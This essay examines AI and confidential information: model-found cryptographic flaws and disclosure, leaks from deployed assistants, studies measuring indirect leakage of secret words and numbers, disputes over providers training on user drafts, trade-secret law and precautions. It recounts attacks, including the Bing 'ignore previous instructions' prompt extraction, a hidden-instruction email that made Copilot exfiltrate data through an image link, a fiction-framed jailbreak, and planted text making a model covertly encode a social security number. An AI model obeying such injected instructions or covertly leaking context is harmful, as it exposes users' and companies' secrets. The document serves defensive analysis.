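The most serious discoveries have the fewest published details. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, working independently, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws have nothing to do with the lattice results, and neither company sees them as an immediate danger to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

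### When an unknown flaw becomes a secret

These discoveries only partly fit the risk that Weidinger and colleagues described in 2021. Their NASA example involved information that was already classified, but nobody knew about the symmetry in HAWK before the model found it, so no owner lost control of a secret.

Knowledge of a flaw is still an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, because his definition requires only true information that may help someone do harm. It also becomes a secret once the finder decides to withhold it. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported are now secrets of this kind, and they are unusually hard to keep because the mathematics is public. A sufficiently capable model elsewhere could find the same weaknesses without access to any confidential document.

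### Disclosure and the time that repairs take

Coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor before publishing, helps defenders if users install the fix before attackers find the flaw on their own. Faster discovery by models gives defenders a head start, but it also shortens the time before someone else finds the same flaw, while writing, testing and installing a fix still takes weeks or months. Experts whom Todd cites in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* consider fixing flaws the real bottleneck.

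An attacker can also infer a flaw from its public fix by comparing the old and new versions of the program and deducing what the vendor changed and why. If the fix is incomplete, it reveals a weakness that attackers can still exploit. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, says that a growing share of fixes later turn out to be incomplete.

Restricted access can lengthen the head start. In October 2026 Anthropic merged its security programmes into three tiers and gave more vetted teams access to models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening safeguards meant to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such limits keep a capability from casual attackers for a while, but they do not bind other developers, and both companies concede that American laboratories are not the only ones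 doing this research.

Cryptography takes the longest to repair, because organisations everywhere have to replace it in their own systems. A US order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish replacing it, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migration forward to the first half of 2027. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, and upgrading cannot protect the data they have already copied.

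In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) objects that the government won't identify the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain the matter are staying quiet. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already halted AI cryptography research at the laboratories, and argues that such a ban is unwise and won't work.

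Withholding the methods of attack is easy to defend, since administrators don't need them to upgrade. The case for withholding the names of the affected systems is weaker. Naming them would tell attackers where to look, but the official guidance already lists methods to remove, and Valsorda drew his conclusion from it within hours. Hostile intelligence services can read it just as closely. Ordinary administrators, who have to decide which systems to replace first, are the most likely to miss what it implies.

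## What happens to confidential material given to a model in use?

People also give models secrets directly, for example by pasting a contract into a chat or connecting an assistant to a company's files. This was less common in 2021, when Weidinger and colleagues mostly considered what a model might reveal from its training data. Today's assistants search internal documents, keep notes on earlier conversations, and send emails or run programs for their users. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) describes always-on assistants that store credentials and proprietary instructions in memory files, which become part of the model's context.

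Once a secret is in the context, the model can leak it in its output. The company that runs the model can also keep the conversation and use it to train later models or to study its customers. Researchers have demonstrated leaks in model output many times. The evidence about what providers do with conversations comes mostly from two disputes in September 2026, and neither of the researchers who complained claimed to have proof.

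### Leaks from deployed assistants

In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, told Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was written at the beginning of the document above. The chatbot printed its confidential instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name. The leak did little harm, but Microsoft confirmed that the text was genuine, making this one of the few cases in which the owner of a real, non-personal secret has confirmed that a model revealed it.

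The trick worked because a model receives its developer's instructions and the user's message as one sequence of tokens. Models are trained to give the developer's instructions priority, but this only makes disclosure less likely, whereas a file permission blocks every unauthorised request.

If an assistant has access to email and files, an attacker can also manipulate it without talking to it. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email, followed the instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then sent the data to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

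### Secrets behind a password

In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can control access to information as a file permission does. They used GPT-4o to generate 500 scenarios, each with a password and a short piece of confidential information that the tested model was allowed to reveal only to a user who supplied the password. A program searched the model's answers for exact copies of the password or the confidential information.

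When users without the password asked directly, the four OpenAI models revealed nothing and the three Google models almost nothing. Small models did worse. Qwen-3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, gave away the password itself in 36% of cases. The researchers then tried a jailbreak, a message designed to get round a model's rules. It presented the request as fictional and denied that a password was needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of correct refusals fell from 100% to 40%. GPT-4o still revealed nothing to users without the password, but the share of users with the right password who received the information fell from 83% to 38%.

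These figures cover only the final answers. Many models first write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the request. Sam and colleagues found that these traces often contained the confidential information. This is hard to avoid, since a model deciding whether it may release a secret tends to write the secret down. Some products show these traces to users, and developers often store them in logs. Turning reasoning on also tended to make models worse at withholding information from people without the password. All of these models are at least a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

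### A secret word that shapes a story

Models can also reveal a secret without stating it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. They then showed a model two stories written with different secrets and asked which one matched a given secret word. Random guessing would be right half the time. In another version, they told the model writing the story to avoid all themes, images and words that might suggest the secret.

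| Model | Correct guesses, "do not reveal" | Correct guesses, "actively hide" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

The secret word never appeared in a story, but when it was "violin," Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

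Scores far below 50% also show a leak. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and speeds off in his car. The story looks so unlike patience that the guesser picks the other option. A reader who knows about the instruction can reverse the guess, and for GPT-5.4 the reversed guess would be right 91% of the time.

The stricter instruction did help against readers who had no candidates in mind. Guessers with up to 20 attempts named the word in 45 of 210 cases under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stricter one. So the risk depends heavily on what the reader already knows. An investor who suspects that a company will buy one of two rivals needs only a slight hint to work out which, while someone with no idea of the company's plans would learn very little from it.

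Leakage also depended on the type of writing. Jokes of about a dozen words revealed nothing, partly because models repeated stock jokes. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Five models also wrote five-paragraph essays, and only Llama 4's essays clearly leaked. This is mildly reassuring for companies, since a business report is closer to an essay than to a short story.

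### Numbers recovered from ordinary answers

Fairoze and colleagues used secrets that are easier to score. They gave eight commercial models a random number of one, two, four or eight digits and told them never to reveal it. They then sent harmless, unrelated requests, and the attacker saw only the text of the answers. All eight models refused every direct request for the number.

The attack begins with practice on the same model. The attacker inserts made-up secrets, records the answers and learns how they vary with each digit. Given the victim's answers r₁ … rₖ to the prompts p₁ … pₖ, the attacker then chooses the digit d that makes those answers most probable:

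best guess = the d that maximises P(r₁ | p₁, d) · P(r₂ | p₂, d) ⋯ P(rₖ | pₖ, d)

The researchers fine-tuned a small language model as a decoder to make this prediction. In the best configurations, it recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini. Against Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, it did no better than chance on secrets of four or more digits.

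The four-digit result is more impressive. The researchers drew 1,000 secrets, and there are only 100 two-digit numbers, so the decoder's training data probably included nearly all of those numbers. With 10,000 possible four-digit numbers, most of the test secrets must have been absent from the training data.

Fairoze and colleagues think the decoder's main clue is that a model told to protect a number avoids it when writing other numbers. The decoder guessed about 5% of Opus's digits correctly, no better than chance, when the instruction was a terse one-line rule, and 64% when it was a long, detailed confidentiality policy. A company that writes a more emphatic rule may therefore make the leak worse.

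The attacker has to know the secret's length, and the instructions have to single out the protected value. Accuracy falls quickly as secrets get longer. For eight-digit secrets, the best result was 41% of individual digits correct. Access keys usually have at least 20 characters drawn from a larger alphabet, so this kind of passive reading is hardly a threat to them, though it is a threat to short PINs.

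An attacker who can insert instructions into the context does much better. Fairoze and colleagues planted text in a realistic test agent that made the model encode a nine-digit social security number in a prearranged feature of its output. They recovered the whole number from Opus in about 74% of trials and from Gemini in about 41%. The method would work equally well on a nine-digit contract price.

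### From artificial secrets to real documents

A random word or number has a known format, a single right answer and no connection to the task. Real confidential documents differ in ways that both lower and raise the risk. A strategy paper contains hundreds of facts, and an outsider may not know which to look for. But an assistant usually reads the paper because it bears on the request, so the paper's contents influence the answer much more than "violin" influences a story. Holtzman and West give the example of a financial assistant that must not mention its company's shortage of capital. When it writes a report on another subject, phrases such as "running out of money" appear in the text.

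The test closest to real use involved invented personal histories. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to detect facts from these histories, such as an illness or a financial setback, in an assistant's routine writing. It detected 64% of the facts that were present, but also reported 32% of those that were absent. An attacker would get a useful hint but would often be wrong. Nobody has yet published a comparable test on a company's real plans or designs. The experiments show that a model's output can depend on a secret it never mentions, but their percentages don't apply to an office assistant.

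### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Outsiders can rarely tell what happens to conversations that a provider keeps. The best-documented dispute about this concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. There is a $1 million prize for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, collaborated privately on related problems for most of a year. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they used Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, and on 15 August 2026 they solved a version of the problem for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, with an external force acting on the fluid.

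OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. The group of agents that found the Navier–Stokes solution had about 10,000 working on the problem. It found the solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI contacted the two mathematicians the next day.

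Buckmaster then asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. In a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he said that OpenAI did not answer his question about training but told him that the model had not looked up user data. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

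OpenAI published its proof on 8 September. It wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. The next day, Smithsonian Magazine reports, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training.

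The later statement covers the August breakthrough, which matters most, but not the earlier months of the project. It is based on records that only OpenAI can inspect.

The proofs do not settle the matter. OpenAI said that they differ significantly, and its Euler result concerns a fluid with no external force. But Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, though OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied any influence. The similarity could have an innocent explanation, since Buckmaster credits the basic approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI had also assigned separate groups of agents to every version of the problem, so it did not need a tip to try the one with an external force.

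The rumour certainly did reach OpenAI. The news that someone had succeeded was enough to start a multimillion-dollar effort, which makes it an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms. Willison compares it to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone's agents to find the flaw. The rumour spread through people, so a ban on training would not have stopped it.

OpenAI's phrase "de-identified data" also describes a privacy measure that can leave confidential content unprotected. Removing Buckmaster's name from a draft protects his identity but leaves the secret mathematics intact.

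### The enzyme dispute

A similar complaint arose in biology that month. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) that Claude agents had found an unusual system in DNA with only high-level direction from its scientists. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. Its layout resembles part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but its function is unknown.

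Mario Rodríguez Mestre had kept drafts of his University of Copenhagen dissertation on a private Claude account. He said they described "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) adds that his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

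Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's search relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the company suggested. Recul notes that four of the Anthropic paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that earlier studies had already identified one of the system's three parts. Two groups could also find the pattern independently, since it is in the DNA itself. The case for a leak is weaker here than in the Navier–Stokes dispute because Mestre's drafts are unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare the two findings.

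Customers could test for some kinds of training by planting canaries like those of Carlini and colleagues in their drafts and checking later models for them. Finding a canary would be strong evidence that the drafts were used in training, but not finding one would mean little, because a model could learn a useful method from a draft without storing any of its sentences.

### What many conversations reveal together

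A provider can learn from conversations without training on them. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. When these scientists develop a specific research question, they typically supply the idea themselves and ask the model to refine or evaluate it. Their messages therefore contain early, unpublished ideas.

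Liao and colleagues studied how scientists use the product, and did not try to discover what anyone was about to publish. But a similar analysis could reveal that several leading laboratories had all begun asking about the same protein, even if each message were harmless on its own and included no name. This is the triangulation that Weidinger and colleagues described, but with private conversations instead of public documents. The risk matters more now that AI companies do their own research. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, asks what happens when the company that supplies researchers' tools can also outspend them on the same problem.

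### Reasonable steps and *Trinidad v. OpenAI*

Uploading a trade secret to an outside company's model can weaken the secret's legal protection even if nobody sees it again, because a court may doubt that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

*員工擅自將營業秘密輸入 ChatGPT 法院判恐失保密保護* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary of an article on the legal site JD Supra, describes *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, in which someone voluntarily uploaded a claimed trade secret to a platform such as ChatGPT without an agreement obliging the provider to keep it confidential. The court found that this directly weakened the trade secret claim and might defeat it.

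The missing confidentiality agreement is probably the deciding factor. Companies routinely store secrets with outside firms and keep their protection because those firms promise confidentiality. By that reasoning, a business account with a confidentiality clause should be much safer than a free personal one.

The case is harder when an employee uploads a secret without permission. In 2023, after its engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT, Samsung restricted the use of such tools. An employer that bans unapproved tools and supplies an approved one can argue that it took reasonable steps to protect the secret, but one that knew about the uploads and ignored them has a weak case. 葉 also describes a Connecticut company that went to court to recover information after an employee recorded confidential meetings with the transcription service Otter.ai.

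### Which precautions work

Instructing a model not to reveal confidential material is the weakest precaution. It stops most direct requests but fails against some jailbreaks, and a detailed instruction can itself create the pattern that reveals the secret. A filter that searches the output for the secret will also miss indirect hints, such as a story about a stringed instrument. If a company has to rely on an instruction, the experiments suggest that a short one is safer.

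Limiting access works better, because a model cannot leak what is not in its context or parameters. An assistant should retrieve only files that the user is already allowed to open, and ordinary software should check passwords before the model receives anything. A separate program can hold an access key and use it on the model's behalf. Some secrets still have to be in the context, such as a confidential contract that a user wants help with. In those cases the assistant needs limits on where it can send text, which would have blocked the image trick in Copilot.

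A contract can limit what the provider does with confidential material. According to Mills, OpenAI says that it doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, and personal users can opt out. A contract also gives the customer a legal claim if the provider breaks it, and helps show that the customer took reasonable steps to keep the material secret. But the customer can't see whether the provider complies, and a ban on training may still let the provider analyse conversations for other purposes. A careful contract would restrict both uses and allow an independent audit.

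Deleting conversations after a short period limits what a thief, a curious employee or a court can obtain, but it cannot undo training already done on them. Deletion promises also have exceptions. In 2025 a US court hearing copyright claims ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, although the order did not apply to enterprise customers.

A company can avoid using a provider by running a downloadable model on its own computers. It has to secure and maintain the system itself, and may have to accept a less capable model. The model can also still leak confidential material in its output. Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, both downloadable, were among the models that leaked the most in the story experiment. Much smaller models revealed nothing in their stories, but some of them gave away the password in the password test.
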